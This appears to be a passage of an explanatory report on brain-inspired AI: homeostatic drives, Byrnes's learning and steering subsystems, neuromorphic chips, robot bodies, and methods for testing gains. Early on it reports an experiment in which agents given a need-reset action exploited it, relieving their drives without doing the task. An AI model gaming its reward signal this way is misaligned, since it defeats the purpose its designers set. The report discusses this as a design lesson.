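The designer can also penalise only deficits, an option in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). With squared distances, the second meal would then earn +100, and the agent would have no reason to burn off the excess. This rule makes sense for a battery, but not for a motor that can get too hot or too cold.

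### A need the agent can switch off

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward with an upper limit is hard to exploit. An agent in a simulated room had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening the door. In some runs it also had an action that reset all three needs to zero.

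The agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it.

The reward formula doesn't favour this outcome. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, while one that reset its needs once or twice and then finished the task could earn at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7 and acted almost at random. A likely reason is that opening the door brings no relief to an agent that has just reset its needs, so its drives no longer guide it towards the goal. But that doesn't explain why, in one setting, agents with a reset action learned the task in only 1 of 20 runs, while agents with no drives learned it in 11 of 20.

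A penalty of 0.1 points for each reset solved the problem in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 solved it in only three. But a builder may not know every shortcut in advance, so it is better to look for and remove actions that change a sensor's reading without changing the body.

The experiment also gives a reason not to credit homeostasis too much. In the same setting, the drives without a reset action helped a lot and led to success in all 20 runs, but needs that stayed relieved worked about as well as needs that kept growing back. The benefit came mainly from rewarding the agent for useful steps, such as picking up the key, which a designer can do without homeostasis.

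### Juggling several needs

An agent with several needs also has to identify which one is urgent. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that died if it ran out of food or water, and whose readings of its own body were often wrong. It chose actions that it expected to bring those readings close to preferred values, rather than learning from reward. One version read each of four internal signals correctly 65% of the time. Another read the signal for whichever need seemed most urgent correctly 90% of the time and the other three 57% of the time, so the total accuracy was the same.

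Over 11 layouts, the attentive agent survived 41% of its 60-step trials and the uniform agent survived 20%. An agent that focused on its least urgent need did worse than both. The uniform agent was a weak baseline because it gave equal attention to a fourth signal, a dummy that never changed. An agent that mostly ignored the dummy could have read all three real needs correctly 85% of the time with the same total attention. Mostly ignoring the dummy might work as well as shifting attention.

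Language models have had trouble with two needs at once. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep a randomly drifting number near its target. At each step the model chose how much to add and earned one point per unit. Once the number was more than 10 from the target, though, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps and could see its full history.

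Both models mostly succeeded when they had one number to manage. With two independent numbers, they sometimes did well for dozens of steps and then kept raising one that was already too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to a number that was more than 10,000 above its target. The model gained 325 points for this and lost about 110,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions.

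They give examples of these failures but no rates, and both models are far behind those available in late 2026. The test is still worth repeating on current models because it takes few resources, and a shorter test or one that produced only a single score would have missed the problem.

A drive can also include another agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that could carry food to a trapped partner, with an episode ending if either ran out of energy. Agents that could estimate the partner's energy but had no stake in it kept both alive for about 350 steps. When half of the partner's drive counted towards their own, they lasted more than 2,000. It is hardly surprising that agents share food when sharing earns reward, but the comparison shows that information about a need doesn't create a motive to meet it. (A later section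 discusses whether such motives make an agent safer.)

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

In all these experiments, the designers knew which variables mattered and could measure them directly. The problem was harder for evolution, because a genome can't specify which neurons will represent a friend or a bank balance. Those neurons acquire their roles through experience, yet people still care about friendship, money and professional respect.

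Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has proposed a solution that starts by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate reactions, along with the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

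The steering subsystem needs its own senses. In mice, a brainstem circuit detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird of prey, and triggers escape. The circuit couldn't rely on the visual cortex, because the neurons that recognise birds might end up anywhere in it.

### How an innate circuit can use a learned concept

Byrnes's bridge between the two is a short-term predictor, a learned circuit that tries to anticipate an innate signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. Suppose a robot has a fixed sensor that outputs 1 when current flows into the battery. The robot also has a learned network of 1,000 units, one of which has come to respond to the charging dock. Its builders don't know which one. The predictor receives the activity x of every unit and calculates

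p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

All the weights start at zero. After each prediction, the program corrects them:

change in wᵢ = 0.1 × (sensor − p) × xᵢ

If only the dock unit is active when the robot docks, the unit's weight rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first docking and reaches 0.88 after 20. Seeing the dock, or planning a route to it, then produces a strong prediction of current. A fixed circuit can reward plans that raise this prediction, even though the circuit contains no concept of a dock. If the robot looks at the dock without docking, no current arrives and the weight falls.

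Byrnes uses a loop to extend this over longer periods. When the steering subsystem has no definite information, it returns the predictor's own output as the training target. When something definite happens, such as current flowing, it uses the actual outcome instead. Each prediction therefore learns from the one a moment later, and the expectation of current spreads back from the dock to the corridor leading to it. This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, in which the value of the next state, V(s′), corrects the value of the current state, V(s). As *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains, a predictable jump in value means the earlier situations were undervalued.

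Reward is only one of the signals that such circuits could predict. Byrnes calls the circuits Thought Assessors and suggests that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, for signals such as goosebumps, crying or running away. In one of the best-developed examples, an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects mild danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or play fighting. A Thought Assessor that predicts laughter could gradually learn to respond to jokes.

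### Many cost functions

In a related 2016 proposal, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued that evolution probably gave the brain many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal of that species needs. Most AI systems, by contrast, train with one or a few broad objectives. In Asterisk, he connects his proposal to Byrnes's steering subsystem and uses a 2012 computer model to show how simple signals could build on one another. The model had an innate detector for one object moving another, which helped it learn to recognise hands. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it could then use hands to learn to tell where someone is looking.

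There is good evidence that brains use specialised teaching signals and can calculate some of them from learned memories. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. When a young songbird practises, some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the adult song the bird memorised. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards.

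Marblestone also points out that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. This fits the idea of a complicated innate teacher, but these regions also control breathing, temperature and many reflexes, and might need many cell types for those functions alone.

The division is not completely strict, because when the cerebellum recalibrates the reflex that steadies the eyes, the new setting moves into the brainstem. Thought Assessors are more speculative. Nobody has traced one from a learned social concept to an innate reaction and back, and Marblestone says the details are not fully worked out. A builder can still try the idea, because training extra outputs to predict sensor readings is ordinary machine learning.

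### Choosing and combining the drives

Two drives, battery charge and motor temperature, are probably enough for the shoebox-sized robot to begin with. A drained battery or an overheated motor can end a run, and the robot can measure both charge and temperature. Curiosity might help during training, but Metoyer found that a need to see new views worked less well than a standard bonus for novelty.

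The drives need a common scale. A motor 10 degrees too hot may be in more danger than a battery 40 points below full, but squaring those distances gives 100 for the motor and 1,600 for the battery. Dividing each distance by the distance at which the part fails, then squaring the result, gives a better comparison. If the motor fails 20 degrees above its setpoint and the battery fails 80 points below full, both contribute 0.25.

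It is tempting to combine everything into one signal. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) adds the fraction of the battery that is missing to the fraction of the mission time that has passed, with a weight for each. With equal weights of 0.5, a robot with 30% charge halfway through its mission gets

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6

A robot with 80% charge and no time left also gets 0.6, though it should hurry and the other robot should recharge. The policy therefore needs to see each variable separately as well. Another option is to give each drive its own learner, which *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) found helpful.

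The drives also have to compete with the robot's actual job. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) multiplies the homeostatic cost by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each crossing, which uses 5% of its battery. Let the drive be the square of the missing fraction, and let the robot look only one crossing ahead. At half charge, a crossing raises the drive by

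0.55² − 0.50² = 0.0525

With λ = 10, this deducts about half a point, so the robot carries on. The deduction for a crossing never gets large enough to make it stop, so it runs until the battery is flat. With λ = 15 it stops to recharge at about 36%, and with λ = 50 at about 82%. A robot that planned further ahead would behave more sensibly, but the team should still test a range of weights before choosing one.

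Some responses should bypass learning altogether. A robot should cut power to an overheating motor without waiting for the policy, because the mistake it would learn from may destroy it. A leg reflex also has to act faster than the policy can. For less dangerous cases, the discussion of Byrnes's short-term predictor suggests starting the predictor with weights that produce the innate response, then letting it improve with experience.

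The team has to record each need separately to find bad settings, because a total can hide the fact that an agent is neglecting some of them. When needs grew too fast in Metoyer's room, many agents kept picking up and dropping the key. Their need to pick things up stayed low, while their other two needs stayed close to maximum.

A robot that leaves the dock as soon as its battery is full and returns when the charge drops to 98% will oscillate, spending its day going back and forth. It needs a wider gap between the two thresholds, such as docking below 30% and leaving above 90%. Two drives can also conflict, as when the robot turns back halfway to the dock because its motor is getting hot, then turns round again because its battery is low. Adjusting the drives' weights may not help. The robot may have to stop and let the motor cool, in which case the battery threshold must leave enough charge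 for the wait and the rest of the trip.

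## Running the agent on brain-like chips and in a body

A robot's computer runs on the same battery as its motors. Engineers design neuromorphic chips so that the computer uses less energy. These chips keep memory beside the circuits that compute, and they do most of their work only when an event, such as a spike, arrives. A well-designed body also reduces the computer's energy use because it needs less control.

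### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

In an ordinary computer, a network's weights sit in a separate memory chip, and the processor has to fetch them. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) puts the energy of one addition at about 0.054 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the energy of fetching 64 bits from separate memory at about 1,300 picojoules. One fetch therefore uses as much energy as about 24,000 additions.

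A neuromorphic chip divides its memory into small blocks and puts each block next to a simple processor, called a core. The weights stay in place, and only spikes travel between cores. Sending a spike to a neighbouring core still takes about 3 picojoules, as much energy as 55 additions.

Suppose each of 1,000 units in one layer connects to the same 1,000 units in the next. A conventional network uses every connection once. A spiking network uses a connection only when the sending unit fires, but it has to run for several steps, four in this example.

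| Network | Operations |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 multiply-adds |
| Spiking, 2% of units fire at each step | 4 × 20 × 1,000 = 80,000 additions |
| Spiking, 30% of units fire at each step | 4 × 300 × 1,000 = 1,200,000 additions |

The quieter spiking network does 12.5 times fewer operations than the conventional one, but its energy saving may be smaller. Suppose each weight takes 8 bits, all the weights sit in separate memory, and one fetch brings in eight neighbouring weights. The conventional network uses every weight and makes 125,000 fetches, which take 163 microjoules. The spiking network uses only the weights of the 20 units that fired. If those weights are far apart in memory, nearly every fetch brings in only one useful weight. The network then makes about 80,000 fetches, which take 104 microjoules, so it uses only 1.6 times less energy. Storing each unit's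 outgoing weights side by side would restore the full saving.

The power a processor draws constantly can hide even that difference in energy use between networks. A processor that uses 1 watt when idle consumes 20,000 microjoules in the 20 milliseconds between the shoebox-sized robot's decisions, whichever network it runs.

Estimates for whole networks also show that memory access strongly affects energy use. *SpikeQ* (2026) estimates that memory access accounts for 79 to 92% of the energy used by a spiking image classifier. In *STEP* (2025), a spiking transformer needed slightly less energy for arithmetic than a conventional transformer using low-precision numbers, but more energy in total.

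Yan and colleagues made the comparison fairer by pairing each spiking network with a conventional network that can express the same range of outputs. Over five steps, a spiking unit can fire between zero and five times, and a conventional unit can send any of these six counts once as a 3-bit number. With energy figures like those of Intel's Loihi chip, the five-step spiking network used less energy than the conventional one only if fewer than 5.7% of its units fired at each step.

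Running a spiking network for more time steps usually makes it more accurate but uses more energy. With three steps, a spiking image classifier used about as much energy as its conventional counterpart, and both were about 82% accurate. With seven steps, both reached 93%, but the spiking version used 2.2 times as much energy. These results come from a model of the hardware and apply only to networks that count spikes. A network that uses the timing of single spikes might need fewer spikes.

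Running a spiking network on a graphics processor saves even less. These processors typically handle 32 units in lockstep and can skip a group only if all 32 are silent. If 2% of units fire at random, the chance of that is

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

so the processor can skip about half of the work, although 98% of the units are silent. With 30% firing, it could skip about one group in 90,000.

### Loihi and SpiNNaker

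SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, has about a million small, ordinary processors. In Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explains that the processors sleep until spikes arrive, and that keeping memory local restricts which algorithms can run. Because the processors are programmable, they can run almost any model of a neuron, which makes SpiNNaker convenient for simulating parts of the brain.

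Loihi's circuits are more specialised. In the second version, Loihi 2, each spike can carry a whole number of up to 24 bits, but the cores can't calculate with fractions. The robot and drone measurements below all come from Loihi chips.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) used Loihi 2 to steer a simulated Astrobee, a robot that floats inside the International Space Station. They trained a conventional policy and converted it into a network whose units send only changes in their values. If the threshold for sending is 0.1, a unit whose value goes from 0.50 to 0.56 to 0.63 sends nothing at 0.56 and then sends 0.13. The receiving unit adds up the changes.

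Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules per decision, compared with 0.217 for a workstation graphics processor, and was slightly faster, at 4.3 milliseconds instead of 4.9. But it steered the robot badly. On a simple 50-centimetre move, the robot stopped 20 centimetres from the goal, compared with 2 centimetres for the conventional version. On moves to random positions, the errors were 40 and 6 centimetres, respectively. The team suspects that errors from encoding the signals as spikes and rounding them built up along the way.

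The comparison also favored Loihi because the baseline was a workstation graphics processor, which is far more powerful than this job needs. The policy has only about 5,200 weights, and Astrobee's own processor had already run a similar one in space. The team used a graphics processor because the simulator required one, but a cheap microcontroller would have been a more informative baseline.

*Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with embedded processors, using the same method of sending only changes. A network for steering a car used 1.31 millijoules per image on Loihi 2 and 21.94 on a Jetson Nano, a small computer that many robots carry. A second network spent much of its time on Loihi 2 waiting for input and ran somewhat slower there than on a better Jetson. Sending fewer spikes barely reduced Loihi 2's power use, because the chip drew most of its power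 constantly.

### What the drones measured

A 2023 drone shows how much a comparison between chips depends on what one counts. Its downward-facing event camera fed a spiking network on Loihi, which estimated the drone's motion so that it could hover, land and fly sideways. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023) compares the vision network on Loihi and on a Jetson Nano. The table uses the paper's results for fast motion, with the Jetson in low-power mode. The second row gives the energy per pass, calculated as total power divided by the number of passes per second.

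| Measurement | Loihi | Jetson Nano | Advantage of Loihi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per pass, above idle | 27 µJ | 86,000 µJ | about 3,200 times |
| Total energy per pass | 3,450 µJ | 160,000 µJ | about 46 times |
| Total power while running | 0.95 W | 2.24 W | 2.4 times |
| Passes per second | 274 | 14 | about 20 times |

The comparison favors Loihi because the Jetson had to simulate a spiking network, which it does inefficiently. But the team measured a board with 32 chips, and the drone carried only two, so the constant power draw on the drone was probably lower. Both systems used recorded input already in memory. The best conventional network was also more accurate, and the version for Loihi had about 50% more error.

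In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) gave a drone the harder task of flying around obstacles to a goal. The drone's spiking navigation network used about an eighth as much power on Loihi as a conventional version used on a Jetson Orin NX. In simulation, each version reached 139 of 144 goals. On the real drone, the spiking version reached its goal in seven of ten flights indoors and nine of ten outdoors.

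But Loihi wasn't compatible with the drone's onboard computer, so the chip was attached to a separate computer and exchanged data with the drone wirelessly. The drone still carried the Jetson, which turned the camera's signals into a description of the surroundings, so the total saving must have been much smaller than seven-eighths.

Even a chip that used no power would add little to most drones' flight time, because the motors use far more power than the computer. Suppose the motors use 100 watts and the battery lasts 15 minutes. Replacing a 3-watt computer with a 1-watt chip lowers the total from 103 to 101 watts, which adds about 18 seconds. A low-power chip helps much more in a device that stays still. In *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire*, Eldeborg Lundin, Winzell and colleagues (2025) combined an event camera with a neuromorphic chip to watch for drones,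 and they say the device could run for over a year on a battery.

An event camera records brightness changes at each pixel within microseconds, instead of recording frames, so it sends little data when the scene is still. This suits a spiking network, but slow motion produces weak signals. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues' drone reached slightly fewer goals when it flew slowly, because distant objects triggered fewer events and its estimates of their distance were less accurate. The 2023 drone could land under flickering lights, which triggered many events, but not in near darkness, which triggered almost none. Zador and colleagues recommend combining events with ordinary images, as the retina combines brief and sustained signals.

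### A device modelled on the cerebellum

In July 2026, *Nature Communications* published a study of a new electronic part called a memtransistor, which stores information and computes in the same place. Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026) reports that the device detected abnormal heartbeats within a fifth of a heartbeat, with over 98% accuracy and about 10,000 times fewer computer operations than conventional AI.

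The memtransistor is made of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that can be a few atoms thick. When voltage is applied in one direction, the device's response to repeated pulses builds up, like that of an excitatory synapse. When the voltage is reversed, the response starts strong and then fades, like inhibition. The two responses balance while the input stays regular. An unexpected change upsets the balance, and the network can use the imbalance as a warning signal.

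According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, the researchers measured how individual memtransistors responded to pulses and used the results to simulate a network. The device itself did not analyse the heart recordings, although the university's account reads as if it did. Rambler's *Изобретен мемтранзистор для ИИ, работающего как мозжечок* describes the physical hardware as a row of ten devices.

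The 10,000 figure refers to calculations, not energy, and comes from a comparison with a standard transformer on the same heart data. A transformer is also an inefficient way to spot an irregular heartbeat, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from copying the cerebellum. A small conventional network that looks for sudden changes would be a better baseline.

Real devices may also be less well matched than simulated ones. Suppose excitation and inhibition should both be 100 during a normal heartbeat. If one device responds 10% too strongly, the constant imbalance of 10 could trigger false alarms or hide a real change. Designers could calibrate each device, but that takes extra circuits and energy. Unlike the cerebellum, the current design also can't learn that a repeated surprise has become normal. The team plans to work on this next.

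### Obstacles for a builder today

Digital chips such as Loihi avoid the problem of mismatched devices, but they are awkward to use. Jiang and colleagues had to split their network between two computers, partly because Loihi supported too few types of neuron and operation. Stewart and colleagues relied on Intel's proprietary software to run their network. A team that needs an unusual layer may have to redesign its network or wait for the manufacturer to support it.

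Low precision is another constraint. Rounding the 2023 drone's weights and internal states to fit Loihi raised its vision error from 39% to 50% above that of the best conventional network.

None of these controllers learned on the chip either. Their builders trained them on conventional computers and then copied the weights to the chip. Loihi can apply simple local learning rules, such as the three-factor rule, while it runs, but backpropagation is much harder to implement on it.

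The shoebox-sized robot probably doesn't need such a chip. If its policy has 100,000 weights and runs 50 times a second, it needs 5 million multiply-adds a second, which a cheap microcontroller can do. The team would save more energy by improving the legs than by switching to a brain-like chip.

### How springs and tendons help the controller

Suppose a robot's foot lands on a bump 5 millimetres high. A leg spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre shortens by 5 millimetres and pushes back with 5 extra newtons. The spring responds immediately because it needs no sensor or calculation, while the robot's central policy might take 20 milliseconds to respond. A damper, which resists fast movement, then keeps the robot from bouncing.

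A cable that acts as a tendon lets the builder put a heavy motor in the body, so the leg is lighter and takes less force to swing. But springs and cables make a leg less precise. With the same spring, an unexpected load of 5 newtons moves the foot 5 millimetres from its target position.

A controller's timing has to suit the material of the body it controls. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes a simulated jellyfish in which muscle activity spreads across the bell at the speed at which the bell naturally deforms, creating a resonance that makes swimming efficient. A controller that sent the same signals faster or slower would lose some of this efficiency.

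### Why delay can make a robot fall

Feedback works badly when the information is old. Suppose a bump tilts a robot by 1 degree, and every 10 milliseconds the controller removes half of the tilt that it measures. Without delay, the tilt falls to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 degrees. Now suppose that each measurement is 30 milliseconds old:

new tilt = current tilt − 0.5 × (tilt 30 ms ago)

The tilt stays at 1 degree for 30 milliseconds, then falls to 0.5 and 0. The controller keeps pushing because it is still responding to the old tilt. The robot tips to −1.25 degrees, swings back to +1.5 and eventually falls. Reducing the correction from a half to a tenth makes the robot stable again, but the tilt takes 170 milliseconds to drop below 0.1 degrees, instead of 40.

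A controller can do better by using the commands it has sent since the measurement to estimate the present tilt, then correcting for that rather than the measured tilt. Wang-Chen and Ramdya mention a 2025 study in which Karashchuk and colleagues used a three-stage controller, based on the layout of the fly's motor circuits, to investigate walking with long delays.

For a robot, the total delay from sensor to movement matters. *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021) describes a test rig that analysed images 20,000 times a second on Loihi and 1,000 times a second on an ordinary processor. The Loihi system tracked rapid rotation better, but the motors took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond, so much of its speed went unused. The 15-millisecond exchange between brain and body in Eon's virtual fly adds a similar kind of delay.

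Better software is often a cheaper way to speed up an agent than a new chip. In *RIO* (2026), a robot arm running the same model took 581 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action with one software package and 130 with another. A humanoid controller in *ReactiveBFM* (2026) had to run 50 times a second. On the same Jetson Orin, it ran 16 times a second with standard software and 78 with an optimised version.

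Some delay in a robot's decisions does no harm. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) tested simulated robots on tasks with moving objects. The robots completed about 88% of the tasks even when decisions took five times as long as in the fastest version. They completed 52% when decisions took ten times as long as in that version, and 28% at twenty times.

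### Local loops in the fly

A map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that local loops, like the reflex for caught feet, are the normal arrangement. The researchers traced the connections through the brain and nerve cord, identified which body parts the neurons serve, and simulated how strongly signals from one neuron would influence another.

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the strongest influence on the neurons controlling a body part usually comes from sensors in that part. Sensors in the throat, for example, have the most influence over the throat's muscles. Weaker long-distance connections link these local loops, and groups of neurons appear to coordinate walking, feeding, grooming and escape. Rachel Wilson of Harvard University, who worked on the map,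 suggests that the central brain may act as a supervisor.

The map supports giving each leg its own fast control, but it doesn't show that the brain matters little. A weak signal can determine where an animal goes, just as a light touch on a steering wheel turns a car. Wilson calls it a mystery how the brain's weak connections have such a large effect on behaviour. The influence scores also come from a simulation of the wiring, and researchers have yet to test most of the loops in living flies.

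Local control also lets a robot's legs respond when the central computer fails or a cable breaks. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe a model of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, in which each part of the body responds to the force of the water around it. The model can keep swimming after its spinal cord is cut.

### Moving to a new body or out of the simulator

A controller learns the properties of its body along with its task. Suppose a team fits the shoebox-sized robot with legs of the same shape that are 20% longer and 20% heavier. A leg's resistance to swinging depends on its mass times the square of its length, so it rises by

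1.2 × 1.2² ≈ 1.73

and the same motor torque accelerates the leg only 58% as quickly. The foot arrives late and may hit an obstacle that it used to clear. Zador and colleagues regard such failures as useful, because they reveal assumptions about the body that nobody had written down. A few hours of new data can be enough to adapt a large conventional model, as Google DeepMind found, but a fixed reflex won't adapt unless its builder retunes it.

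A simulated body also differs from a real one. Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out that simulated animals usually have rigid parts and simplified muscles, and that modelers often adjust muscle strength to fit because it is hard to measure. A controller can come to depend on these guessed strengths.

The 2023 drone met more air resistance than its simulator had predicted. Its learned controller multiplied the inputs by fixed weights, so the drone settled below the target speed. A hand-tuned controller reached the target because it kept increasing its command while any error remained. Jiang and colleagues blame their drone's failures partly on noisy depth measurements and partly on its camera, whose narrower view missed obstacles that the simulated camera would have captured.

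Builders often deal with this by varying mass, friction and delay at random during training, so the controller can't rely on exact values. The ranges still have to include the real robot's values. The shoebox team could check its delay by filming someone tapping a foot sensor and counting the frames until the leg moves. At 240 frames a second, each frame lasts about 4 milliseconds.

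## Testing how its behaviour differs from that of a conventional network

An agent can work well in its body even if the borrowed feature contributes nothing. To find out what the feature does, a team has to compare the agent with a conventional network that has all the agent's other advantages. The team's specification already includes the predicted gain and the matched baseline, but a fair comparison is hard to run.

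### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction, the measure and the number of trials before testing. A team that tries 20 independent measures at 5% significance should expect about one positive result by chance, even if the feature does nothing.
2. Match the training data, parameters, computation and tuning effort. Otherwise the feature may get the credit for a larger network or a more patient engineer.
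3. Remove the feature and retrain. This rules out the possibility that the rest of the system was doing the work, as ARC Prize found when it replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer.
4. Put a scrambled version of the feature in its place and retrain. This rules out the possibility that any structure of the same size would do, which is the explanation that the digital sphinx suggests for lifelike walking.
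5. Retrain every version from several random starts, to rule out one lucky run.
6. Test all the versions in conditions that were missing from training. This rules out a gain that exists only in familiar conditions.

The second step is often impossible to complete because a spiking network usually needs more training than a conventional one. *Population-Coded Spiking Neural Networks for High-Dimensional Robotic Control* (2025) reports that a spiking policy learned more slowly and erratically but eventually reached a similar success rate. If both networks stop training early, the conventional one performs better, but if each trains until it stops improving, the spiking one gets more data. The team should report both comparisons.

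A network's random starting point can affect its score more than the feature being tested. In *Proxy Target* (2025), a conventional network averaged 7,503 points on one control task over five training runs, with a spread of 3,713. Two identical networks trained on that task could easily get very different scores, and a builder could mistake the difference for an improvement.

### How many trials to run

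Suppose the conventional agent succeeds in 60% of trials, and the team hopes that the feature raises this to 70%. The team accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The corresponding multipliers are 1.96 and 0.84, and the average success rate is 65%. Each system then needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

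independent trials. With only 40 trials per system, as in each location of the 2023 drone study, the better system would have to succeed about 87% of the time for the same chance of detection.

The team with the shoebox-sized robot predicted that its reflex would cut failures from 20% to 10%. The formula gives 199 crossings per version, so the planned 200 are just enough. But the team also agreed to end the project if failures stayed above 15%, and distinguishing 15% from 20% would take about 900 crossings per version.

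The trials also have to be independent, and repeated flights by one trained network are not independent tests of its design. Suppose ten networks make 36 flights each, and the results of flights by the same network have a correlation of 0.05. The effective number of trials then shrinks by a factor of

1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75

so the 360 flights are worth about 131 independent ones. Training more networks helps more than flying the same ones again.

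### Vision models with a copy of the visual cortex

Researchers have run most of these controls on image classifiers. They usually test the classifiers on corrupted images, which have ordinary problems such as noise, blur or fog, and on adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to cause a wrong answer.

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) put a model of the primary visual cortex (V1) in front of a convolutional network. The model has fixed filters for edges and stripes, simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons. Networks with this front end outperformed the originals by 18% on a benchmark that combined corrupted and adversarial images. The gain was uneven, and the conference's published review of the paper (NeurIPS, 2020) describes the networks as only marginally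 more robust to image distortions.

*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared two front ends. One drew its filters' properties from measurements of primate neurons, and the other drew them evenly from the same ranges. The team trained four networks with each front end, without the artificial noise. On corrupted images, networks with the biological mixture were 7.85% more accurate than a plain network, in relative terms. Networks with the even mixture were 8.72% less accurate than those with the biological one, losing the whole gain. This is good evidence that the mixture of filters matters, though a mixture found by an ordinary search might work just as well.

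The benefit also depends on the network behind the front end. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) retested the V1 model on two standard networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and added a model of the retina and the relay between retina and cortex. The table gives relative changes from the plain network, averaged over four training runs.

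| Front end | Clean images (ResNet18 / VGG16) | Corrupted images (ResNet18 / VGG16) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small drop | +10.3% / +2.8% |
| Retina | −0.7% / −3.0% | +12.7% / +13.7% |
| Retina, then V1 | −4.0% / −3.4% | +18.1% / +20.7% |

Reporting relative changes makes the gains look large, since a rise in accuracy from 20% to 22% would count as a 10% improvement. Still, the measured improvement in accuracy on corrupted images persisted after retraining and with a different network.

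The results for adversarial images are less secure. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to test brain-like vision models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. They had to drop all seven models with a V1 front end because AutoAttack couldn't run on them, and they suspect that the original study overestimated these models' robustness. They didn't measure a lower score, so this is a reason for doubt but not a failed replication. Dapello and colleagues had also included controls for this problem. Among the 118 remaining models, similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness.

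### Training networks to match brain recordings

Researchers can also leave the architecture unchanged and train one layer to match recordings of human brain activity while the network learns to classify images. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes networks matched to seven successive visual areas. Accuracy under attack increased from networks matched to early areas to those matched to later ones. Matching random noise or brain activity from the wrong images produced no such gain. The team trained each version five times, so the experiment follows most of the steps above. However, the robustness scores come from a gradient-based attack, and a gradient-free one would be a useful check.

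Shao and colleagues then tested a popular explanation for the gain. People recognise objects mainly from medium-sized detail, and the networks that relied more on this detail were also more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But new networks trained to rely on medium-sized detail became less robust, and training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only a little. Matching the brain seems to change something else that matters more, and nobody has yet established what.

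*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine networks trained on adversarial images with recordings from monkeys' visual areas, and found that the training had not made the networks more similar to the monkeys. How well a model predicts brain activity reveals little about its weak points. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that standard models with equally good predictions were sensitive to largely different changes in the image.

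### A fly's visual system under attack

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) tested the fly-vision model of Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues against unusually good controls. The task was to judge whether an approaching object would hit the observer. One control network had the same kinds of neuron as the fly model but not its exact wiring, and had about five times as many connections. The team then pruned this network to the fly model's 1.51 million connections and trained it further.

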